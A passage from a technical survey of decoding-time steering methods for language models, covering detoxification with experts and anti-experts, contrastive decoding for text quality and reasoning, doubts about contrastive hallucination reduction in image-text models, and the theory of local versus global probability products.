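*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on the same task. Each model wrote replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan, and Perspective API scored the replies. The paper also introduced a method that uses the log-ratio but, like self-debiasing, lowers a token's score only if the toxic prompt makes that token more likely.

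| Method | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT-7B | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.253 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| One-sided log-ratio | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.193 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The one-sided rule can be applied much more strongly than PREADD. On the three larger models, it multiplies the log-ratio by 24 for the tokens it penalises, whereas PREADD's multiplier was 1.5. At 24, a token that the toxic prompt makes only 10 per cent more likely loses nine-tenths of its weight. Llama 2's perplexity still fell, from 13.5 to 11.1, because the rule never boosts a token that is unlikely in both runs.

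Self-debiasing failed on GPT-2 XL, although Schick and colleagues had used it with the same λ to cut that model's toxic continuations by a quarter. The two tests used different prompts and worded the added sentence differently, so the method may be sensitive to both. FUDGE, which doesn't depend on the model understanding a description, did slightly better than PREADD on the two smallest GPT-2 models. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute this to the small models' weaker understanding of the prompt.

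### What a prompted anti-expert reveals about the base model

If a description of abuse is enough to produce an anti-expert, the base model must already represent abuse in some usable form. The method uses no labelled examples to link the description to particular words, so the model must have learned that link in pretraining. Schick and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving a model a text, asking whether it contained, say, a threat, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Over six attributes, with 20,000 texts for each, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 72.7 per cent of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 model was right 87.3 per cent of the time.

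Instruction tuning can't explain these results. GPT-2 was not instruction-tuned, and Schick and colleagues chose a version of T5 that had not been fine-tuned on other tasks. Pei and colleagues used the base models OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B. Dekoninck and colleagues used base models for their detoxification tests and the chat version of Llama 2 for separate experiments on style.

A failed prompt doesn't show that a model hasn't learned an attribute, because the wording may not elicit what the model has learned. GPT-2 Small barely responds to a description of toxicity, yet Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size into an effective anti-expert. A successful prompt also doesn't prove that the model represents the attribute the prompt's author had in mind. The prefix about gender stereotypes moved "hairdresser" in the wrong direction, so whatever it evoked was not simply stereotyping. Even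 a model that can recognise and imitate abuse may be unable to write a good reply in its place.

### Later ways to avoid training experts

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the experts and the contrasting prompt with token counts. Its method, SWAI, counts how often each token occurs in texts of the wanted class and in texts of the other classes. It converts the counts into a log-odds score and divides by the standard error, which keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores. At each step, it takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. SWAI is a form of weighted decoding with an automatically built word list. Each token's score is the same in every context, so context affects the adjustment only by determining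 which 100 tokens are candidates.

An and colleagues used base versions of Llama with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge whether each text belonged to the requested class. The reading-level and politeness figures below are for the larger model. Random guessing would score about a third on those two tasks and a half on toxicity.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
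|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, reading-level accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points, so the gain comes from the word statistics. The comparison with GeDi and DExperts is less informative, because these baselines performed at or below chance and were probably badly matched to the task. On toxicity, where DExperts worked, the two methods performed similarly, with DExperts slightly ahead on F1 score (0.585 against 0.552), which balances missed cases against false positives. Word counts are better suited to controlling reading level, which depends heavily on vocabulary, than to detecting abuse written in ordinary words.

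*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used prompts for both the expert and the anti-expert. One prompt describes a careful, respectful assistant and the other a hostile one, and the DExperts formula combines the logits produced with each prompt with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Trache inferred from each person's past ratings which kind of toxicity bothered them most, and chose the pair of prompts to match. Trache then measured the distance between an answer's six Perspective API scores and those of an answer the person had accepted.

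At α = 2.2, this distance shrank by 12.7 per cent with both prompts and by 9.6 per cent with the anti-expert alone. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 70.6 to 70.2 per cent with both and to 68.5 per cent with the anti-expert alone, so a prompted expert seems to protect the model's other abilities. The reductions in distance are uncertain, because results varied widely between random seeds. At α = 0.25, the distance grew by 8.7 per cent with both prompts and by 15.3 per cent with the anti-expert alone, although such weak steering should barely change the answers.

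Trache doesn't specify whether the model was the base or the instruction-tuned version of Llama. This matters because both prompts address the model as an assistant, a role that instruction tuning teaches. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) clearly depends on this role, since it contrasts a chat model's logits under a custom system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, with its logits under a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Increasing α strengthens the custom persona and weakens the default one. *SyRuP* (2026) adds a learned reward signal to a similar contrast so that the model follows its system prompt more closely. In a chat model, such a contrast may draw on both instruction tuning and what the base model had already learned, and it's impossible to distinguish their effects from the steered output alone.

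## Subtracting a weaker model to improve quality: contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a small general-purpose language model from those of a large one. It needs no labelled examples, further training or special prompt, and it aims to improve writing in general rather than control one attribute such as politeness. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed that large models repeat themselves and drift off topic, and that small models do so more often. Text that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one (the "amateur") should therefore contain fewer of these faults.

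### The method

Contrastive decoding looks for the continuation of a prompt that maximises

log P_large(continuation) − log P_amateur(continuation),

which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A token qualifies only if its probability under the large model is at least κ times that of the most probable token at that step. Li and colleagues set this plausibility threshold κ to 0.1, so if the top token has a probability of 0.5, the others need at least 0.05. Each step goes as follows:

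1. The large model computes its next-token probabilities, and the method discards every token below the threshold.
2. The amateur computes its own probabilities for the tokens that remain.
3. Each of these tokens gets the score log P_large − log P_amateur.
4. Beam search adds the score to the running total of the partial text and keeps the five partial texts with the highest totals.

DExperts adds a log-ratio to the base model's score. In contrastive decoding, the log-ratio is the whole score, and the large model's probability otherwise matters only for passing the threshold. A token that barely passes can therefore outscore the most probable one. In an example from the paper, the large model gives high probabilities to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which already appear in the text. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the amateur's probability for it is far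 lower, so "1961" gets the highest score.

Li and colleagues also weakened the amateur by hiding all but the last token of the prompt from it, which raises the scores of words that depend on the prompt. If the expert and amateur are the same model, this gives the mutual-information score from the 2015 chatbot experiments. For GPT-2, they also set the amateur's temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, to 0.5. A temperature below 1 concentrates the amateur's probability on its most likely tokens, which are often repetitions, so the subtraction penalises them more.

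### Two failures of bare subtraction

Without the threshold, subtraction can choose absurd words, like the stray token in the soup example. The Honolulu example shows this in a real model. The token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Both probabilities are negligible, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second, which gives the token a log-ratio of 10.6, the highest in the vocabulary.

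Subtraction can also reject a token that is obviously right. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is only 0.0006. A token with a probability of 0.0002 under the large model and 0.0001 under the amateur would score 0.69 and be chosen instead.

The threshold fixes both problems. "NetMessage" falls far below it. After "unic", any other token would need a probability of at least 0.099, but all the others together have only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate. In general, no other token can qualify once the top token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + κ), or about 0.91. Many more tokens can qualify when the large model is less certain, up to 91 if the top token has a probability of 0.1.

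### Tests on news, Wikipedia and stories

Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories and generated 256 more tokens. They paired GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small, and the base model OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) with OPT-125M (125 million). Coherence measures how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt, using numerical representations of both. MAUVE measures how similar a collection of generated texts is to a collection of human ones. Diversity multiplies the shares of distinct word pairs, triples and quadruples, so repetition lowers it. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

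| Domain | Method | Coherence | MAUVE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Greedy | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| News | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| News | Contrastive | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | Greedy | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | Contrastive | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Stories | Greedy | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stories | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
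| Stories | Contrastive | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

OPT-13B showed the same pattern, with coherence scores of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.62 under contrastive decoding. Its stories were also nearly as diverse as those from nucleus sampling (0.89 against 0.93).

Human judges also favoured contrastive decoding for coherence, preferring it 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling on average across both models and all three domains. For fluency the ratio was only 1.4, and the judges leaned towards nucleus sampling for GPT-2 XL's stories, by 49 per cent to 40.

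Much of the measured gain in coherence seems to come from withholding the prompt from the amateur model. Giving the amateur the whole prompt lowered GPT-2 XL's coherence to 0.63 for news, 0.60 for Wikipedia and 0.53 for stories, erasing more than half of its advantage over nucleus sampling in each domain. These figures may be unreliable, because the appendix prints identical ones for a different ablation. Human judges only slightly preferred the version that withheld the prompt, by 42 per cent to 40.

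Contrastive decoding assumes that larger models have fewer faults, which holds better for repetition than for coherence. Under greedy decoding, 71 per cent of four-token sequences were repeats for GPT-2 XL, compared with 40 per cent for the largest GPT-3. But when text was sampled, the two models had similar coherence scores, 0.56 and 0.57.

### Which parts of the method matter

Removing the threshold cut MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01 and raised perplexity from about 18 to 200,000. Diversity rose to its maximum of 1.0 because the output was gibberish with no repetition.

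The contrast matters just as much, because with an amateur that gives every token the same probability, the method only searches for the most probable text. Greedy decoding has the same aim, and it does badly in the table. Li and colleagues also compared log-probability with the log-ratio on Wikipedia text. Under the large model, repetitive output had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human text. The log-ratio reversed the order, with 0.21 for repetitive output and 0.62 for human text, but it barely separated human text from sampled text, which scored 0.59.

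Within the GPT-2 family, text quality improved as the difference in size between the two models grew. The largest model paired with the smallest did best, while two copies of the same model produced repetitive text. But the amateur can be too crude. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, lowered MAUVE to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes so many other mistakes that subtracting it doesn't isolate the large model's faults. The two models must share a vocabulary but can have different training data, as with GPT-J and GPT-2 Small, which reached a MAUVE of 0.93.

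Searching for the highest-scoring text worked better than sampling tokens in proportion to the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, sampling lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85, slightly below ordinary nucleus sampling, and diversity from 0.89 to 0.81. Some of the advantage over nucleus sampling therefore comes from search, but the coherence gain doesn't, since coherence stayed almost the same with sampling.

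The method failed on summarisation. When Li and colleagues subtracted a small summarisation model from a larger one, the resulting summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than summaries from ordinary beam search did. Even a small model's most probable output is usually good for summarisation or translation, so subtraction penalises sensible choices.

### A weighted form

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the threshold but made the strength of the contrast adjustable. In their version, the score of token v is

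(1 + α) log P_large(v) − α log P_amateur(v),

which equals log P_large(v) + α log(P_large(v) / P_amateur(v)). They write β for the steering strength α. This is the anti-expert-only formula from DExperts, with the amateur as the anti-expert.

As α grows, the ranking of tokens approaches that of the original method. Dividing every score by α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

(1/α) log P_large(v) + log(P_large(v) / P_amateur(v)).

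The first term shrinks towards zero, leaving the original score. The threshold also limits its effect on the ranking. With κ = 0.1, no candidate is more than ten times as probable as another under the large model, so their log-probabilities differ by at most log 10, or about 2.3. The two methods can therefore rank a pair of tokens differently only if their log-ratios differ by less than 2.3/α.

The table shows the change for the soup example, with invented probabilities. All three tokens pass the threshold.

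| Next token | Large model | Amateur | Ratio | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| salty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| peppery | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The original method would choose "peppery", which has the highest ratio. At α = 0.5, which O'Brien and Lewis used for most experiments, the large model's most probable word still scores highest.

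### Gains and losses on reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis applied this version to LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters. The amateur had 1.5 billion parameters and the same training data. The prompt for the maths word problems included eight examples with written-out steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The scores below are percentages for the 65-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Without contrast | With contrast |
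|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv, school maths word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| SVAMP, school maths word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH, harder maths problems | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare arithmetic expressions | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step questions | 69.5 | 71.5 |
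| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA, science facts | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains are mostly on problems that take several steps, and the losses are mostly on factual recall and arithmetic. Without written-out steps in the prompt, contrastive decoding did not consistently improve results on GSM8K. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell more with smaller models, and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped from 66.4 to 62.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that contrastive decoding amplifies whatever the large model has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems that are too hard for both models, such as those in MATH.

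They also looked for the source of the gains. In 26,000 sampled GSM8K solutions, contrast reduced copying from the question, which doesn't help solve the problem. A manual check of 100 problems found fewer missing steps (20 instead of 22) and misunderstandings (21 instead of 24), but more arithmetic errors (8 instead of 4). These differences are too small to establish much. The threshold alone doesn't explain the gains. It brought no benefit when the model sampled several solutions and took the majority answer, whereas the full method with 20 solutions raised the score from 68.0 to 74.0 per cent.

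The amateur's ability mattered more than its number of parameters. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the GSM8K score from 51.0 to 49.9 per cent, but a checkpoint of the same model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0. Subtracting an early checkpoint emphasises what models learn late in training, which O'Brien and Lewis compare to taking one more training step.

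The extra computation was slight. They estimate it at 3.25 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, including the cost of slightly longer answers.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more exact explanation. Suppose that as models in one family grow, a token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The amateur and the large model give two points on that line. Extending the line beyond the large model predicts the logit of a still larger one, and the weighted formula does exactly this. For models of size s_large and s_amateur, the size of the hypothetical model is

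s_large × (s_large / s_amateur)^α.

For the LLaMA experiments, α = 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters. On this account, a wide size gap helps because it extends the line further for the same α. The two models should also have similar training data, because otherwise the line reflects the difference in data as well as size, and the subtraction reverses the amateur's biases.

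The straight line can't hold very far, however. On GSM8K, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 per cent at α = 0.25, 56.8 at α = 0.5 and 44.6 at α = 1. By the formula, α = 1 corresponds to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which should do at least as well at school maths as one with 65 billion. The theorem doesn't cover the original method either, because that method's score gives the amateur at least as much weight as the large model. No positive α is large enough to do that, so no finite model corresponds to the method.

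Extending the line can rank an obvious answer too low, an error Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question clearly indicate bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, so its logit has little room to grow. The amateur gives the rarer word "Invertebrates" a very low logit and the large model gives it a moderate one, so the line for "Invertebrates" is steep and extending it puts that word first. This resembles the "unicorn" problem, but the threshold may not help here, because "Invertebrates" is plausible enough to pass it.

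Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. They fit an exponential curve to each token's probability across models of several sizes from one family, and estimate the value it approaches as size increases. They then fine-tune the amateur so that subtracting it gives these estimates, so generation takes the same compute as before. The table shows perplexity on the correct answer for Pythia, a family of base models. Lower is better, and they chose the best amateur temperature for each task.

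| Method | LAMBADA | CommonsenseQA | QASC with facts supplied | QASC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.264 | 8.380 | 5.702 | 8.127 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2.237 | 6.176 | 5.693 | 7.741 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 2.132 | 5.882 | 5.020 | 7.766 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.188 | 8.140 | 4.783 | 7.612 |

LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and QASC consists of science questions. On QASC, the new method helped only when the prompt supplied the relevant facts and so made the answer more obvious, as the theory predicts. The CommonsenseQA result is harder to interpret as extrapolation in model size. Contrastive decoding improved perplexity about nine times as much as moving to the 12-billion-parameter model, but accuracy rose only from 65.8 to 67.1 per cent. Some of the perplexity improvement probably comes from sharper or flatter probabilities rather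 than from better knowledge of the answers.

#### When the errors of the two models match

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, describe the subtraction in terms of errors instead of size. Let ε be the typical error in the large model's logits compared with those of an ideal model, and kε the typical error of the amateur, with k greater than 1. If the two models err in the same direction on every token, the error after subtraction is

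(1 + α)ε − αkε = (1 − α(k − 1))ε.

With α = 0.5 and k = 2, subtraction removes half of the error. If the errors are independent, it instead adds the amateur's errors to the large model's, and the variance becomes (1 + α)²ε² + α²k²ε². With the same values, the typical error grows to 1.8 times its original size.

This fits the failure of the trigram amateur, whose mistakes had little in common with those of the large model. The first formula also shows why too much contrast is harmful even when the errors match perfectly. With α = 1 and k = 4, the result is −2ε, which is twice as large as ε and in the opposite direction.

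Tao and colleagues tried contrastive decoding on models they had fine-tuned on small datasets, using an earlier checkpoint as the amateur model. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on legal questions and 1.2 on logic but fell by 0.4 on maths.

### Contrast in newer reasoning models

Contrastive decoding has since become the name of a family of methods. In the survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any method, including DExperts, that adds a weighted difference between two sets of logits. Some of these methods contrast a model's later layers with its earlier ones, and others contrast a fine-tuned model with its base model.

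Running a second model remains a practical drawback. *LightReasoner* (2025) lists this and the need for a large gap in ability between the two models as the method's two main limits. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay by using a fast drafting model to propose several tokens at a time. The large model and the amateur then check these tokens together, which leaves the output distribution unchanged. With models of about 8 billion parameters, this was on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding. They also found that the contrast is usually weak. At 81 per cent of positions, the winning token's log-ratio was between −1 and 1, so at α = 0.5 the contrast changed that token's weight by a factor of at most 1.65.

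The contrast therefore has a large effect on only a minority of tokens, and some newer methods choose where to apply it. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both expert and amateur. The amateur is given a copy of the model's reasoning in which a placeholder replaces the tokens the model was most confident about. They apply the weighted formula only when the model's confidence at a step is unusually low compared with its confidence over recent tokens.

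They used problems from mathematics competitions to test this on Qwen3 models, which have had further training to reason at length. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the contrast, averaged over eight runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 77.1 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 42.9 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 → 78.8 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 72.5 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
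| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 81.7 | 68.8 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 50.8 |

Tang and colleagues chose their settings on AIME 2025, so the gains on that test are probably inflated. Scores also rose in all nine other comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because a year of AIME has only 30 problems, so five points equal one and a half problems. Answers to the AIME problems also became shorter.

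Some evidence suggests that a damaged copy of the model makes a better amateur for this purpose than a small model does. *Less is More* (2025) also intervenes only at uncertain tokens, and it contrasts the model with itself in a different context. Using a small model as the amateur instead gave a lower score on Ling-mini-2.0, the only model tested.

Contrasting logits can also shorten a model's reasoning. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) steered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which processed the same reasoning under two prompts, one to go straight to the answer and one to double-check every step. The method subtracted the second prompt's logits from the first's and added five times the difference to the large model's logits. Over 528 problems in maths, science and programming, this removed 31 per cent of the reasoning tokens, while accuracy fell from 70.8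 to 69.9 per cent. Most of the reduction came after the correct answer had first appeared. The small model didn't have to solve the problems, because whether a sentence begins another round of checking depends mostly on its form.

### Doubts about hallucination in image-and-text models

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Several methods try to prevent this by using the same model with worse input as the amateur. Visual contrastive decoding gives the amateur a noisy version of the picture, instruction contrastive decoding gives it a misleading prompt, and self-introspective decoding gives it only the least informative parts of the picture. The amateur should then rely more on what usually appears in pictures, so subtracting its predictions should leave what is visible in this one.

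Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that the reported gains come from something other than the contrast. They generated captions for 500 photographs and measured the percentage that named an object that wasn't in the photograph. "Threshold only" means sampling with κ = 0.1 and no contrast.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
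|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The threshold removes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. On two of the models, the threshold did better alone than with either contrast. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size. On LLaVA, the rate fell from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent for visual contrastive decoding and barely changed for self-introspective decoding (51.8 and 51.5).

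They also asked LLaVA 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. Of the 257 cases in which it wrongly said "yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5 per cent further towards "yes". It did much the same when "yes" was correct. The amateur still recognised most of the objects despite the noise, so the subtraction largely cancelled the information it was meant to bring out. Adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, higher than any of the three contrastive methods.

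The contrastive methods in the caption test all used sampling, so contrast might still improve captions produced by greedy decoding. The detailed analysis of yes-or-no questions covers only one model. But the experiments remove the evidence that these methods work for the reason their designers gave.

The same objection is weaker against the earlier results on text. In Li and colleagues' work, search without a contrast produced repetitive text, which the threshold can't prevent. O'Brien and Lewis already used greedy decoding as their baseline, so their gains can't come from moving closer to it. *Thinking by Subtraction* is more open to the objection because its baseline samples at a temperature of 0.6 and its contrast sharpens the distribution at uncertain tokens. Lowering the temperature at those tokens would also sharpen the distribution, and comparing the two methods would show how much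 of the gain depends on the damaged copy.

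## Which distribution token-by-token steering samples from

DExperts and similar methods multiply probabilities one token at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts by the same factors usually gives a different distribution, and the difference can matter even when both approaches remove every unwanted text.

### Local and global products

Let P(x) be the base model's probability for a whole text x, and let F(x) be a factor that is larger for texts the user prefers. F could be 1 for safe texts and 0 for all others, or it could be the DExperts ratio (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))^α. The global product is

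G(x) = P(x) × F(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P × F over all possible texts. When F is 1 or 0, this is the distribution that rejection sampling produces, and Z is the share of texts that it accepts.

The local product splits F into one factor per token, multiplies the next-token probabilities by these factors, and renormalises before each choice. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, compare the two. Write N₁, N₂ and so on for the totals that renormalising divides by at each step. The local product gives a text the probability P(x) × F(x) / (N₁ × N₂ × …), so

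G(x) / local probability of x = (N₁ × N₂ × …) / Z.

A step's total is small when few of the base model's likely next tokens suit the user. Dividing by that total makes the remaining tokens' probabilities add up to one again, so they no longer reflect how poor the options were. The local product therefore gives too much probability to texts that pass through such positions.

The local product always exists, but Z can be infinite. Loula and colleagues note that Z is finite if F has an upper limit, but a ratio of two models' probabilities has no upper limit. Limiting the length of the text makes Z finite, though a few texts with extreme ratios can still account for most of its value.

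### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and the second ends the text safely or unsafely. The ending is safe with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. A filter that checks only the last token removes the unsafe ending but leaves A and B equally likely.

| Method | A, safe | A, unsafe | B, safe | B, unsafe | Divergence from base |
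|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Filter on the last token | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Exact conditioning on safety | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |

Both methods always produce safe texts, but half of the filtered texts begin with B, compared with a tenth of the base model's safe texts. The step totals account for the difference. The total at the second step is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and Z is 0.5. Multiplying the filter's shares, 0.5 each, by 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5 gives 0.9 and 0.1, the shares among the base model's safe texts.

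The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the steered distribution from the base model, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is the average, over the steered model's texts, of the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the base probability. For the filter it is

0.5 × ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.05) = 1.20.

Exact conditioning doubles the probability of every safe text, so its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. No method that always produces safe texts can do better. For any distribution Q over safe texts,

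KL(Q ‖ P) = −ln P(safe) + KL(Q ‖ P given safe).

The first term is the same for every Q. The second is zero only when Q is the exact conditional distribution, and it is 0.51 for the filter.

The filter does badly because it makes the smallest change at each step, regardless of the effect on the next step. It leaves the first token's distribution unchanged, then changes the second's by 0.11 nats after A and 2.30 after B, an average of 1.20. Exact conditioning changes the first token's distribution by 0.37 nats to favour A, which reduces the average change for the second token to 0.33 nats.

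A classifier that predicts whether the finished text will be safe avoids the filter's mistake. A perfect one gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.1. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which renormalise to 0.9 and 0.1. At the second token, it gives the safe ending a score of 1 and the unsafe one a score of 0. Loula and colleagues state the general result that token-by-token sampling is exact if the score of an unfinished text is the average of F over the base model's continuations of it. This also holds when F takes values other than 0 and 1. FUDGE trains its classifier to predict this average for a yes-or-no attribute, so the local and global products match to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

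#### DExperts with perfect experts

DExperts would not sample from the conditional distribution even with perfect experts. Suppose the expert is the base model conditioned on a safe ending, and the anti-expert is the base model conditioned on an unsafe one. The base model starts with A or B with equal probability, while the expert starts with A with probability 0.9 and the anti-expert with probability 0.1. At α = 1, A gets a weight of 0.5 × 9 and B a weight of 0.5 / 9, so 98.8 per cent of texts begin with A, compared with 90 per cent under the conditional distribution. The divergence is 0.76. At α = 2, almost every text begins with A, and the divergence is 0.80.

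Every text here already ends safely, so the extra divergence reduces variety without improving safety. Sampling from the perfect expert alone would be exact. But Liu and colleagues' real experts were models of online comments or film reviews. They can't replace the base model, and stronger steering can compensate for their errors.

#### How much detoxification has to cost

The formula also gives the smallest divergence that can remove an attribute entirely. If one text in ten thousand is acceptable, that minimum is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats per text. Removing a rare fault requires far less divergence. Roughly 3 per cent of GPT-2 Large's continuations of harmless prompts were toxic, so removing all of them requires −ln 0.97, or about 0.03 nats per continuation.

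Exact conditioning would discard those 3 per cent and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so perplexity should hardly change. DExperts with large experts raised it by about a quarter. Most of that increase must therefore come from how DExperts steers, not from removing the toxic texts.

Low divergence from the base model is useful only if the model's other tendencies are worth keeping. Generating text unlike its usual output requires high divergence.

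#### A case with GPT-2

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for names that fit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They multiplied GPT-2's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, used beam search to find 200 completions, and scored each completion with both the local and the global product.

The local product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". It favours words such as "a" and "my" at the start because they are likely after either prompt. Many different words can follow them, so the products of the two prompts' probabilities at the next step have a small sum. That would make the phrase less likely, but renormalising removes the effect. After "Carl", both prompts make "Sagan" likely, so the sum is larger.

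As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The global product's probabilities correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the local product's at 0.090, which chance could explain. The test used one pair of prompts on one small model, but the local product clearly did not capture what the two prompts had in common.

### What each step optimises

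The local product does have a justification of its own, one token at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues derive it in their framework for combining models, which they call model arithmetic. Take several next-token distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and look for the distribution R that minimises

Σ wᵢ KL(R ‖ Qᵢ).

A positive weight pulls R towards a model and a negative weight pushes it away. Let S be the sum of the weights. Writing out the divergences gives

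Σ R(v) × [S log R(v) − Σ wᵢ log Qᵢ(v)],

where the outer sum runs over the tokens v. Now define R* as the softmax of (1/S) Σ wᵢ log Qᵢ(v). The expression equals S × KL(R ‖ R*) plus a constant. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so if S is positive, the minimum is at R = R*. The best compromise between the models is therefore a weighted sum of their log-probabilities, divided by the total weight.

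The weights can differ from token to token, and some can be negative. But their total must be the same for every token, so that it factors out of the sum. The total must also be positive, because a negative one would make the procedure maximise a divergence instead of minimising it. If a formula's totals vary between tokens, Dekoninck and colleagues adjust the first model's weight to make them equal.

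For DExperts the weights are 1, α and −α, so the total is 1. The objective simplifies to

KL(R ‖ P) − α × (average of log(P⁺/P⁻) under R).

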